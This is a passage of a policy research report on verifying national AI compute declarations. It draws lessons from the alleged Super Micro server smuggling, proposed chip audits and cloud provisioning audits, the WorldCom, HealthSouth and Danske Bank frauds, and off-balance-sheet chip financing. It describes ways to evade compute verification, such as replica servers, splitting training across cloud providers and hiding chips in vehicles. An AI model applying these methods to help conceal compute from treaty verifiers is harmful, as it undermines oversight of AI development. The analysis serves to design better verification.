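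The August audit checked the seller's export compliance, but a financial audit might have done no better. Company-1 supplied about one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), so it was too large a customer for an auditor to dismiss as immaterial. But according to prosecutors, Company-1 did order and receive the servers, and the lie was about who would use them. An auditor testing the sale would have found a matching purchase order, delivery and presumably payment. Jacobs's *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* reports that Super Micro's auditor, Ernst & Young, had resigned in 2024 over concerns about the company's internal controls, but does not link the resignation to the alleged diversion.

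A finance insider reading Company-1's accounts might have asked why the company was leaving such expensive servers in a warehouse, where they earned nothing and lost value every month. Someone also had to pay for thousands of replicas, and that expense would have been hard to explain.

The criminal case is unfinished. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court when Constantin wrote. Börse Express' *Super Micro Computer Aktie* (2026) reported in July that Liaw's trial was scheduled for 2 November. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, written after 13 November, still described the allegations as not established in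 court, although Sun has admitted his own part.

Super Micro is not a defendant, and it says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Taiwan has indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal exports of AI servers, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

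If the allegations are true, the replicas defeated a test of existence by making servers seem present after they had gone. A treaty violator could use the same trick to move declared chips from a monitored hall to a secret one. To hide chips it had never declared, it would only have to keep inspectors away from them.

Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should get the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance and check them on arrival. Inspectors should also look for signs of tampering on the stickers and test that the machines work. A stronger but slower check is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using a cryptographic key stored inside it, which a sticker cannot imitate.

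Another proposal is to give owners 24 to 48 hours to send chips, chosen at random by serial number, to an American embassy or consulate for examination. A chip that had left the country would probably not arrive in time. Removing a few chips should not disrupt a data centre much, since one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that operators already replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a chip carrying another chip's number. The method also works only for chips whose serial numbers the inspectors already have.

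### Audits designed for chips

A company could pay an audit firm for a separate opinion on its compute declaration, as many companies already do for their greenhouse gas emissions reports. The auditor could start from sales records and deliveries, and set its threshold in chips instead of dollars. The closest detailed proposals come from research on American export controls. These proposals mainly concern chips that leave an approved location, but much of the audit work would be the same.

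The least intrusive proposal is Avellar and Grunewald's random tracing of chips through purchase and shipping documents. Unlike in a financial audit, the auditor would compare the company's purchase orders with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving reports. A gap in these records would reveal a shipment that went missing along the way. Avellar and Grunewald do not estimate the cost, but they think software could do much of the reading.

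Their low rating for this method means that a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it alone. Some of the documents also record only what the buyer claims. In end-use certificates, for example, buyers state what they will do with the goods, and NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that a buyer who plans to divert them will not admit it. In the Super Micro case, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user. An auditor would have had to look beyond the paperwork to discover this.

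*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Aarne and Grunewald, March 2026) proposes requiring importers of AI chips to hire a private audit firm accredited by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls. The firm could be one of the big accountancy firms, a company that tests and certifies industrial products, or a new specialist. Its staff would visit data centres at random, check the number of servers and examine a few closely. BIS could penalise a firm that failed to carry out its approved plan. At present, BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and carries out about 1,500 checks a year on all kinds of goods.

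Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if inspectors visited larger sites more often. That is about 39% a month if the chance stays constant. This may be enough to deter a smuggler who wants to stay in business, but it is slow for a treaty that limits training, because training on the 40,000 undeclared chips in the earlier example would exceed the draft treaty's ceiling in less than a day.

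The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. Aarne and Grunewald call this an upper bound because competing firms would look for cheaper methods. But that is only about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low if auditors have to travel to a site, open racks and test machines. Even at ten times that price, the inspections would cost only 0.05% of the chips' purchase price. Aarne and Grunewald also estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme.

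A harder problem is that the importer would choose and pay its own auditor, and an auditor known for finding violations might lose customers. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) examined a global clothing brand's audits of working conditions at its suppliers and found that in-house auditors did better audits and recorded more violations. The equivalent for a treaty would be auditors employed by the verifier. The evidence comes from only one brand, but it is a good reason for the verifier at least to choose the auditor, even if the importer pays.

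BIS would also have to supervise the auditors well. Parisa Salehi, a lawyer and former inspector general, discusses a recent official audit that found BIS was not effectively monitoring some of its checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong.

Export auditors would still be testing existence, that is, whether the chips they were hired to track are where they should be. They might notice extra machines during a visit, but they would not visit a site that nobody had told them about. A treaty could partly address this by giving auditors the chip makers' sales records, so that they could start from everything sold in a country instead of what each owner declared.

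Rented chips need a different kind of audit. Avellar and Grunewald propose compute provisioning audits, in which a cloud company would calculate how many FLOP it had supplied to each customer from its billing records and its logs of which chips each customer was assigned. Where it could not measure utilisation, it would assume a standard figure. It would also check that each customer's jobs added up to the chip-hours billed, and would report the totals twice a year to BIS or an accredited auditor. These audits could expose a developer that had understated its training compute.

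If a customer's total was below the treaty's limit, the customer could not have trained a banned model on those chips. A higher total would be less conclusive, because it would include inference.

Customers could also split their work between cloud companies. Training a model on 1,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation takes about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If a developer rented 250 of those chips from each of four companies, each company would report less than 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24. The developer would need fast links between the four clusters, or a training method that worked without them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies pool their information, much as banks do to detect fraud. The verifier would also have to recognise that four customers with different names were the same developer.

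Avellar and Grunewald rate provisioning audits as medium in effectiveness, meaning a sophisticated adversary could still evade them. Their ratings are untested judgments, and they assessed costs only in general terms. The audits would also reveal how much computing power each customer uses, which many developers regard as a commercial secret. In July 2026 American export rules did not directly regulate access to cloud computing, so BIS would have had to impose the audits as a condition of selling chips to foreign cloud companies.

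## How finance staff uncovered corporate fraud

In three well-documented corporate scandals, employees noticed a mismatch between two records that should have agreed. They worked at WorldCom, an American telephone company; HealthSouth, an American hospital company; and Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. None of the cases involves AI, but each shows what happens after someone inside an organisation sees a mismatch. In all three, people knew or suspected that something was wrong long before the public did.

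| Company | Records that disagreed | Who could see both | Time before exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCom | Capital spending that managers had approved, and capital spending in the general ledger | Asset accountants and the staff who tracked capital spending | 14 months from the first false transfer |
| HealthSouth | Ledgers of individual facilities, and the corporate books | Headquarters accountants, some of whom took part | About seven years of inflated income |
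| Danske Bank | A customer's public accounts, and the bank's record of its payments | Branch staff who looked up the public accounts | Almost five years from the first written report |

### WorldCom's prepaid capacity

WorldCom paid other companies to carry some of its calls and data over their networks. These payments, called line costs, made up about half of its expenses. During the boom of the late 1990s, it signed long, fixed-price leases for network capacity, but customer traffic grew more slowly than it expected. By 2001, line costs were typically more than 50% of revenue, but WorldCom told investors they were about 42%.

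*Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), written for WorldCom's board, explains how the company's executives closed the gap. From April 2001, accountants moved part of each quarter's line costs from expenses to asset accounts, under the name "prepaid capacity". These were ordinary running costs, which accounting rules required WorldCom to deduct from profit at once, although the name suggested that it had paid in advance for something it would use later. Recording them as assets meant they would reduce profit only gradually, through depreciation.

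A manager had suggested this treatment in July 2000. The controller, David Myers, and the director of general accounting, Buford Yates, rejected it because they found no support for it in accounting rules. Nine months later they went along with it, apparently because the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, had decided to use it.

WorldCom's *Sworn Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1)* (2002) lists quarterly transfers totaling $3.055 billion for 2001 and $797 million for the first quarter of 2002. The later investigation found a slightly higher total, $3.883 billion. Of this, $3.506 billion had gone into asset accounts, and the rest was other improper reductions in line costs.

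A genuine purchase at WorldCom began with an Authorization for Expenditure, which managers used to approve and track the money. The prepaid capacity had no such document, so spending in the general ledger no longer matched approved spending. For the first quarter of 2001, WorldCom announced capital expenditure of $2.235 billion when it had spent $1.691 billion.

Two groups could see both figures. Capital Reporting tracked capital spending, and Property Accounting kept the asset records. Capital Reporting produced two versions of its monthly report and widely distributed only the one that left out the transfers.

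### The accountants who made the entries

Property Accounting had to create assets to match the transfers. It first held the transfers in an account for unfinished projects. In August 2001 Mark Abide, who ran the group, received a copy of the external auditor's plan to examine that account. Six days later he moved the first quarter's $544 million out of it and created ten fibre-optic cable assets of exactly $54.4 million each. The group's records labelled them "SS Capacity", short for Scott Sullivan Prepaid Capacity. In September a colleague recorded the second quarter's $560 million as 12 more assets, including computer equipment and ocean cable.

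Abide asked a colleague in General Accounting what the transfers were, and the colleague told him to ask Myers. Abide then had an analyst, James Howard, trace the money, and Howard found that it came from line costs. The people who kept the asset register therefore knew within months that some of its assets did not exist.

By the end of 2001, several employees were refusing to help. Howard drafted the fourth-quarter entry but sent it to Betty Vinson in General Accounting and reminded her to put her own department's code on it. In Capital Reporting, Brian Higgins refused to divide the sum among WorldCom's lines of business, so his boss, Sanjeev Sethi, did it himself. Sethi also made the next quarter's allocation, because he feared that losing his job would endanger his immigration status.

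For the first quarter of 2002, Abide refused to book the transfer, and Vinson eventually booked it. A staff accountant then refused to assign the money to particular assets and objected when her superiors looked for another analyst to do it. Her supervisor assigned it instead. These refusals took some courage, but they did not stop the fraud, because someone else did the work each time.

Beresford and colleagues partly blame a lack of courage among finance staff for how long the fraud lasted. That seems a little harsh on the junior accountants, who told the investigators that they had nowhere to complain because their superiors were requesting the entries and the internal auditors reported to Sullivan. Taking part also carried legal risk, and Vinson later pleaded guilty and served five months in prison.

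### The audit that missed it and the audit that found it

WorldCom's internal auditors had evidence of the fraud in December 2001, while they were auditing capital expenditure. Higgins had asked whether to remove the transfers from the data before sending it to them, and was surprised when Myers allowed the full data to be sent. A chart made from the data showed that the "Corporate" category had spent $2.3 billion in nine months, about a third of the company's capital spending, compared with $2.9 billion for the division that ran the whole telephone network.

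Glyn Smith, a manager in internal audit, asked Higgins which projects made up the corporate figure. The investigators could not establish what answer he received. Shortly afterwards someone revised the chart, and the final audit report put corporate spending at $174 million. According to a footnote, this excluded line costs and other items. The footnote should have raised questions, because line costs are an operating expense and did not belong in a total of capital spending.

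The internal auditors missed this partly because they were examining how staff spent money in the field and left the financial statements to Arthur Andersen, WorldCom's external auditor. One employee also said that the internal auditors had not wanted to be seen digging in Sullivan's "backyard".

People outside the finance department noticed discrepancies too. Ron Beaumont, the chief operating officer, saw that the published capital spending was higher than the figures from his own organisation, which did most of the spending. He asked Sullivan why, never got an explanation he understood, and let the matter drop. Sales representatives from Nortel, which sold network equipment, complained to WorldCom's engineers that they were not getting their fair share of its capital spending. They may have been comparing their own sales with a published total that was partly fictitious. A chip supplier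 could similarly compare its sales with its customers' compute declarations if those were public, but the warning sign would be a customer that had bought more chips than it declared.

In May 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, moved a second audit of capital spending to an earlier date and widened it to cover some of the accounting. On 29 May her staff asked Sethi why internal reports of capital spending differed. He said that part of the difference was prepaid capacity, about $800 million a quarter, and that he did not understand what prepaid capacity was. Abide told them that he had booked the entries but was not sure what they were. Both men knew considerably more, and neither offered the schedules their groups had used to track the transfers.

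Myers tried to steer the auditors towards other work, and Sullivan asked them to wait until the third quarter, but they carried on. Gene Morse, a manager on Cooper's team, gained access to the computerised journal and quickly found the first entry, which stood out because it was a very large, round number. On 17 June Cooper and Smith asked Vinson for the supporting papers. Vinson referred them to Yates and Myers, and Yates referred them to Myers. Myers said he had no support for the entries and was not going to create any.

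By then, according to WorldCom, Cooper and Smith had already bypassed Sullivan by contacting Max Bobbitt, the chairman of the board's audit committee, on about 12 June. Cooper also spoke to KPMG, which had replaced Andersen as external auditor in May. The board dismissed Sullivan, and WorldCom disclosed the false accounting on 25 June. The SEC sued the next day, and the company filed for bankruptcy within a month. A jury later convicted Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's former chief executive, who received a 25-year sentence.

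The auditors first heard the term "prepaid capacity" less than four weeks before the public announcement. The entries would have been just as easy to find a year earlier, but by June 2002 Cooper's team was examining the accounts and could search the journal. Ebbers had resigned, and the new external auditor had no past opinion on these accounts to defend. Cooper could also take her findings to a director who did not answer to Sullivan. The accountants who had known for a year had the evidence but lacked most of these advantages.

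### HealthSouth's separate ledgers

HealthSouth's internal auditors had a more basic problem, because they could see only one side of the comparison. The company ran rehabilitation hospitals and surgery centres, and accountants at headquarters combined the facilities' ledgers into the corporate books. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth* (2004) describes the fraud. According to the indictment of its former chief executive, Richard Scrushy, HealthSouth overstated its income by $2.7 billion over seven years.

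Accountants at HealthSouth's headquarters used journal entries to reduce the "contractual adjustments" that its facilities had submitted. These are the differences between a hospital's listed charges and the lower amounts that insurers have agreed to pay. Smaller adjustments made income look larger. Under double-entry bookkeeping, false income requires a false entry somewhere else, and HealthSouth's balance sheet included about $1 billion of fixed assets and $370 million of cash that did not exist.

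Comparing the facilities' figures with the corporate books would have shown that headquarters had changed the figures. The chief internal auditor could see the field ledgers but not the corporate books, so she could check only the records from before headquarters altered them. A compliance director found large journal entries but could not tell whether they were false without seeing the supporting papers, which were off limits. The board's audit committee could have demanded access for both of them. Representative Diana DeGette said at the hearing that the committee rarely met and seemed unconcerned that internal audit had no access to the corporate books.

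Michael Vines, a bookkeeper in the fixed-asset department, saw part of the fraud directly when he noticed colleagues recording ordinary expenses as assets, in amounts between $500 and $4,999. By his account, they chose these amounts because Ernst & Young, the external auditor, examined only items of $5,000 or more. He raised his doubts about the entries with his supervisor. After leaving the company in 2002, he contacted Ernst & Young and told it which accounts to look at. The auditor made enquiries and concluded that the matter did not affect the financial statements.

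Vines was right about the entries, but he could have seen only a small part of the fraud. Even entries of $4,999 each would add up to $1 billion only if there were about 200,000 of them. An auditor who looked only at his examples could have dismissed them as immaterial. Someone who receives a finance insider's report of one undeclared delivery of AI servers could dismiss it too, unless they ask what else the company has recorded in the same way.

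The fraud became public in March 2003, after a former chief financial officer who had taken part in it went to the authorities. By November, 15 former executives had pleaded guilty. A jury acquitted Scrushy of the criminal charges in 2005, but in 2009 a judge in a civil case ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. The chief financial officer's evidence exposed the fraud when the bookkeeper's had not, probably because he could describe the whole scheme and say who had directed it.

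### Danske Bank's dormant customer

The Danske case is closer to a false compute declaration, because it began with a company that understated its activity to a public register. Howard Wilkinson, a British trader, ran the bank's Baltic markets business from its branch in Estonia. In Fraud Conference News' *'Accidental Whistleblower' Decries Corporate Irresponsibility*, he recalls helping a colleague get financial information in summer 2012 on a client, a limited liability partnership registered in Britain. He paid £1 to download its accounts from Companies House, Britain's company register. The partnership had described itself as dormant, with no trading and no assets.

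The bank's own records, however, showed that the client was moving more than $1 million through the branch almost daily, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How One Stubborn Banker Exposed a $200 Billion Russian Money-Laundering Scandal* (2018). OCCRP's *Russia Laundered Millions via Danske Bank Estonia* (2018) identifies the client as Lantana Trade LLP and says that up to $10 million a day could have passed through its account.

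Wilkinson first reported the discrepancy within the branch, where someone told him that the client had made a mistake and would file corrected accounts. The corrected accounts were also false. Wilkinson later reported to headquarters that a bank employee had helped the client to "fix the 'error'".

The second filing was much stronger evidence of dishonesty than the first. A company may file the wrong accounts by accident, but this one had been told of the problem and still did not report its real activity. The episode also shows the risk in asking for an explanation, since Danske's internal auditors noted that someone at the branch might have tipped off a customer.

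In September 2013 the branch closed the bank accounts of Lantana and 20 connected companies because of suspicious payments and doubts about their owners, but it kept dealing with similar clients. Wilkinson checked the public register again and found that the accounts filed there were still false. On 27 December he wrote to four people at the bank, including a member of its Executive Board.

He then looked up other clients. According to his slides for a parliamentary committee, published as the Danish Parliament's *Money Laundering* (2018), he reported three more British partnerships in January 2014 and another 12 in March. All 12 had the same registered address, in a town just north of London. "They were all fake", he told politicians in testimony (Jensen and Gronholt-Pedersen, 2018). A dozen similar false filings from the same address are very unlikely to be separate clerical errors.

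Any employee who could see the clients' payments could have bought the same public accounts, but it seems nobody else thought to. In April 2014, Wilkinson complained to senior managers that they had apparently realised only in the previous two weeks that British partnerships filed accounts.

### How the bank's follow-up lapsed

Wilkinson's reports led to a proper audit at first. The *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), which the bank commissioned from the Danish law firm Bruun & Hjejle, describes the auditors' findings. The portfolio consisted of customers based outside Estonia, many of them connected with Russia and other former Soviet states. As recently as November 2012, internal audit had given the branch's anti-money-laundering controls the best of four possible ratings.

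In February 2014, auditors from outside the branch spent four days there and could not identify the real owners of some customers or the sources of their money. An employee told three auditors that the branch left the owners unidentified because the information could cause problems for clients if Russian authorities asked for it. The auditors recommended an independent review of all the non-resident customers. Within days, the bank set up a working group that included two members of the Executive Board.

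The response then weakened. The working group discussed taking action against staff but took none. The compliance department advised that there was no reason to inform regulators, and Bruun & Hjejle found no evidence that anyone had reported the findings to them. The legal department hired an outside consultancy to investigate senior employees, but two members of the Executive Board overturned the decision.

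The compliance department took over with a list of Wilkinson's allegations that omitted the claim that employees had colluded with customers. By June it had confirmed five allegations and was checking two more. The other seven were unverified or only partly verified, and the department planned little further work on them. In October, internal audit's quarterly report repeated a statement from the bank's business side that all the allegations had been investigated.

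The branch had a strong financial reason to keep these customers, who produced 90% of its pre-tax profit in Estonia, according to an internal presentation in May 2014. Headquarters also could not easily check what the branch told it, because the branch used a separate computer system and kept many documents in Estonian or Russian.

In *Response to Questionnaire*, Wilkinson (2018) told the European Parliament that he could find no procedure for reporting his concerns. He said he had not at first considered going to the police or another authority, because he expected a respected Nordic bank to act. By April 2014 he had changed his mind, and he warned the bank that he might report the false accounts to Estonia's financial intelligence unit. Two executives replied that there had been no breaches of Estonian law, only shortcomings in customer documents. He resigned that month and signed a confidentiality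 agreement. In *Money Laundering in the EU Banking Sector*, Wilkinson (2018) records that the bank did not give him even limited permission to speak to regulators until 2018.

Regulators eventually acted on their own inspections. In September 2014 Estonia's financial regulator wrote in a draft report that the branch's system for monitoring customers was effectively not working. The regulator imposed sanctions in July 2015, and its Danish counterpart did so in March 2016. The bank closed the last of the accounts in early 2016.

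The scale became public in September 2018, when the law firm Bruun & Hjejle reported that about €200 billion had flowed through the customers' accounts between 2007 and 2015. The firm expected a large part of these payments to be suspicious but could not say how large. In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit bank fraud, as part of settlements worth about $2 billion.

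Wilkinson worked for the bank of the company that filed the false accounts, not for the company itself. His closest equivalent under an AI treaty would be an employee of a cloud company, lender or electricity utility who knows what a customer is using or paying for. Such a person could expose a false declaration without access to the customer's own books.

The comparison was possible only because company accounts in Britain are public. A treaty's chip register would probably be confidential, but governments might agree to publish less sensitive information, such as each company's total computing power rounded to the nearest 10,000 H100-equivalents. This would let many more people notice large omissions, though not small ones.

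### How often employees expose fraud

These three cases are not a fair sample of what happens when employees see something suspicious. Statistical studies cover more cases, but they also depend mainly on discovered frauds.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, is the best-known study of who exposes corporate fraud. They collected 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, covering 1996 to 2004, and worked out who had exposed each one. They credited employees with about 17% of detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Journalists and industry regulators were also important.

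Employees detected 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. This suggests that rewards encourage employees to expose fraud, though health-care fraud may also be easier for them to see. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person claimed that they were dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result of exposing the fraud.

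The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members about cases they have worked on. Its 2024 report covered 1,921 cases in 138 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, and just over half of the tips came from employees, so employee tips uncovered about 22% of all cases. Internal audit uncovered 14% and external audit 3%.

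These figures probably overstate how effective employees would be at exposing falsified compute declarations. Most of the cases in the association's report involved someone stealing from their employer. Managers usually want to know about theft from the company, so a tip to a supervisor may be enough. An employee who finds a false compute declaration may instead be reporting the supervisor, or a decision that benefits the whole company.

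Both studies also leave out frauds that nobody detected. Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to estimate how common these are in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), using the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. The economists compared how much fraud came to light at these companies and at others, and estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected.

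If employees account for 17% of detections, and a third of frauds are detected, employees expose only about 6% of all frauds. This figure is rough because it combines two studies with different methods. In the earlier example of 1,000 declarers, of whom 50 falsify, employees would expose three of the 50. That would leave 47 falsifiers among the 997 declarers that no employee had reported, so an unreported declarer would have a 4.7% chance of having falsified its declaration, compared with 5% at the start. The absence of reports from a company's finance staff is therefore very weak evidence that its declaration is accurate. Better rewards and protection for employees who report fraud might change this, but no treaty experience shows by how much.

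### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

WorldCom and HealthSouth invented assets, whereas a company that falsified a compute declaration would usually be hiding real ones. When Cooper asked for documents to support WorldCom's prepaid capacity, Myers had to admit that there were none. Hidden chips would normally have genuine documents, so an insider who asked for them would find nothing wrong unless they had also seen the declaration.

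WorldCom's accountants also became suspicious because their superiors asked them to break their profession's rules. A company that lied only in its declaration would not need finance staff to do this, so fewer employees would have reason to object. But if the company disguised its server purchases as building work, the accountants who made the false entries would be in much the same position as Vinson and Abide.

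Falsified compute declarations also differ from corporate fraud in whom they harm. False profits cost shareholders and lenders money once the truth comes out, so some directors and investors have reason to want an investigation. Shareholders in an AI developer might profit from its undeclared chips, at least until the verifier found them. An audit committee whose duty is to shareholders might still act because of the legal risk, but it would have less reason to look for undeclared chips.

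The American cases moved quickly once the evidence reached an authority willing to use it. Courts, prosecutors and the SEC already had power over WorldCom, and false accounts were clearly illegal. Regulators in two countries oversaw Danske, but the case still took years, partly because the bank did not pass on its own auditors' findings. An AI treaty would need an authority with similar power over companies that deceive their own government. If the government itself had ordered the false declaration, its courts and regulators would probably protect the secret, so an employee with the invoices would have to get them to someone abroad.

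## Spending placed in separate companies

HealthSouth's chief internal auditor missed a fraud because she could see only one of two sets of books. AI developers' records are similarly divided when they pay for data centres and chips through separate companies, which they do for ordinary financial reasons. Each company has its own ledger and bank account, so a developer's accountants may have no purchase record for chips that its engineers use every day.

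### Subsidiaries, vehicles, resellers and fronts

A subsidiary is a company controlled by another company, its parent, which usually owns more than half of the voting shares. A special-purpose vehicle is a company set up by a parent or a group of investors to hold one project, asset or debt. It may be a subsidiary, like the CoreWeave company that can borrow up to $3.1 billion, or outside investors may control it. Lenders like vehicles because the parent's other creditors normally cannot claim the vehicle's property if the parent goes bankrupt. A reseller buys chips or servers to sell them on. A front company has a stated business that hides its real owner or purpose.

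A front company gives registries, banks or suppliers a false account of its owner or its business. Investigators need a second record to show that the account is false, as when Danske Bank's payment data contradicted a customer's claim to be dormant. They cannot recognise a front from its legal form, because many honest companies also have no staff and share an address with hundreds of others when an administration firm keeps their books.

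### When a parent counts another company's assets

A group's published accounts combine the parent with every company it controls, as though they were one business. Accountants call this consolidation. They add up the assets and debts of all the companies and remove transactions between those companies, so a sale of servers from one subsidiary to another does not count as income for the group.

Owning most of the votes normally settles who controls a company. With many vehicles it does not, because contracts fix most decisions in advance. American rules then require a company to consolidate a vehicle if it meets two conditions:

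1. It has the power to direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's economic performance.
2. It would bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant to the vehicle.

International rules apply a similar test. A company that meets only one condition leaves the vehicle's assets out of its accounts and usually shows its investment in the vehicle as a single figure. The group's accounts therefore include chips held by a wholly owned subsidiary, even if they are missing from the parent's own asset register, but do not show an unconsolidated vehicle's chips as group property.

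A developer that leases a data centre from a separate company records the lease on its balance sheet only once the lease has started. Even then, it records rent only for the period it has committed to stay or is reasonably certain to stay. A building that will last 20 years may therefore appear as four years' rent, and a building still under construction may appear only in the notes to the accounts.

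### Meta's Hyperion venture

Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how these rules work in practice. Fortune (2025) reports that Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm, owns 80% of the project and Meta owns 20%. The two owners have agreed to fund about $27 billion of development costs. Meta says this covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment, but does not mention chips. Meta will lease the whole campus, so it will presumably buy the servers itself, although it does not state in its accounts who will own them. Meta (2026) reported $106 billion of servers and network equipment on its own books at the end of March, before depreciation.

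Investors paid for most of the construction by buying bonds from a vehicle called Beignet. BlackRock alone bought more than $3 billion of them. Meta will start paying rent in 2029. The rent comes to about $12.3 billion over the initial four-year terms, and Meta can renew for up to 20 years in total. Meta has also guaranteed part of the property's value, so if it leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed threshold, it may have to pay the difference. The threshold starts at about $28 billion and falls over time.

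Meta does not consolidate the venture. It judged that finding new tenants and selling the property are the decisions that most affect the venture's performance, and that it does not control them. Its balance sheet therefore showed only its own stake, valued at $2.37 billion at the end of March. But in the notes to the same accounts, Meta gave its maximum possible loss as $45.99 billion, about 19 times as much.

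IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), a column in a financial magazine, reports that Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounts but listed the decision not to consolidate the venture as a "critical audit matter", a label for unusually difficult judgments. EY described auditing it as "especially challenging". The columnist thinks another auditor might have required Meta to consolidate a similar venture. If so, two developers with identical data centres could publish very different balance sheets even if both reported honestly.

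Each party's accountants see a different part of Hyperion. The last two columns of this table are inferences from the published terms.

| Party | What it has | What its accountants see | What they probably cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 20% of the venture, the leases and probably the chips | Server purchases, rent, the guarantee | Blue Owl's own accounts |
| The venture | Land, buildings, power and cooling equipment | Construction costs, rent from Meta | The number of chips in the buildings |
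| Blue Owl's funds | 80% of the venture | The value of the stake and the income from it | The number of chips in the buildings |
| Bond investors | Beignet's debt | Building progress, rent, terms of the guarantee | The number of chips in the buildings |

Meta also manages the construction and the property for the venture, so some Meta staff will see the venture's costs as well as Meta's own. *Study*, from the newsletter findvalue23, adds that Meta must cover overruns beyond 105% of the budget, which would give its finance department another reason to watch the venture's costs. The newsletter also says that a further company, Laidley, will own the finished campus. If so, a search of property records for Meta's name could miss the site. But Meta disclosed the venture in a press release and in its accounts.

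### Vehicles that own the chips

In July, Meta (2026) announced another venture of this kind, with BlackRock, for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. It again has 80/20 ownership, four-year leases and a guarantee. The buildings and infrastructure will cost about $14 billion. Epoch AI estimates the full cost of a typical data centre of that size at $38 billion, so an investigator who examined only the venture's books might miss about $24 billion of spending, most of it on servers.

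Other vehicles hold the chips themselves. The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, citing the Financial Times, describes a vehicle that was due to buy about a million of Google's TPUs in June for $35 billion and lease them to Anthropic. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone are the main funders. Broadcom, which resells the chips, would cover about $30 billion if Anthropic stopped paying. According to the article, Anthropic could not borrow enough to buy the chips, and neither Google nor Broadcom wanted them on its balance sheet. If a treaty required each company to declare the chips it owned, Anthropic could truthfully leave out all of these.

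Amazon was also discussing such a deal in October, in which it would transfer about $8 billion of Nvidia chips to a separate company and lease them back, according to the Russian-language ServerNews' *Amazon отдаст инвесторам ИИ-чипы на $8 млрд и тут же арендует их* (2026). If Amazon's accountants treated this as a sale, the chips would leave its asset register, but the servers would not move. An investigator comparing two years of registers might wrongly conclude that Amazon had got rid of the chips.

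More deals of this kind are likely. Perera (2026) reports in *The Continuity Stack* that Nvidia announced preliminary agreements in August with six financial firms to create platforms that could finance more than $500 billion of AI infrastructure.

Developers so often place spending in separate companies that doing so is weak evidence of concealment. Suppose 60% of honest developers and 70% of falsifiers use such a company. If 5% of developers falsify their declarations, learning that a developer uses one raises the chance that it has falsified from 5% to only 5.8%. An investigator would learn much more by checking whether anyone has declared the company's chips.

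### If a vehicle's chips were missing from a declaration

Suppose a developer owns 50,000 chips and leases another 30,000 from a separate company whose accounts are not consolidated with the developer's. That company borrowed the money to buy the chips. The treaty requires the developer to declare every chip it uses, but the developer declares only the 50,000 it owns, and the other company declares nothing.

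The developer's procurement officer probably chose the servers and negotiated the price, even if the vehicle's name is on the purchase order. The officer would then know the model, the delivery address and the total of 80,000 chips. But the officer probably has not seen the declaration, and someone who had seen it might assume the vehicle was responsible for declaring its own property.

The vehicle's accountant has the invoices, the asset register and the lease, which show 30,000 chips and list the developer as the user. The accountant would know that the vehicle had filed no declaration, but not whether the developer had included the chips in its own. An accountant at an administration firm, who may keep the books of a dozen unrelated vehicles, has little reason to find out.

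The lender may have the best list of the 30,000 chips. If the loan resembles CoreWeave's, the lender has the racks' serial numbers and can inspect the racks. It does not normally know what other chips the developer has or what the developer told the verifier. The lender mainly cares that the chips exist and the rent arrives, and both conditions are met here.

All three therefore know about the chips but not that the declaration omits them. The omission might also be a mistake. The lawyer who wrote the declaration may have copied the total from the developer's asset register, which lists only the chips the developer owns. A mistake would be much harder to believe if the same lawyer had drafted the lease.

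A treaty could prevent much of this confusion by organising its register by site instead of by company, as Scher and colleagues do. Every chip in a building would then need an entry, whoever owned it. If the entry also named the owner, the operator and the main user, the verifier would know whose records to check. This would also help avoid double counting, where the vehicle and the developer both declare the same 30,000 chips and inflate the world total, and serial numbers would expose any duplicates.

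### Who could join the parts

Some finance staff at the parent regularly work with several of the group's companies. The group treasury arranges guarantees and large payments. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 30,000 chips costs about $526 million a year, and someone in treasury would know which company received the money. The tax department needs to know which company claims depreciation on the chips and where they are, because both affect the tax bill. It often keeps a chart of every company the group has a stake in.

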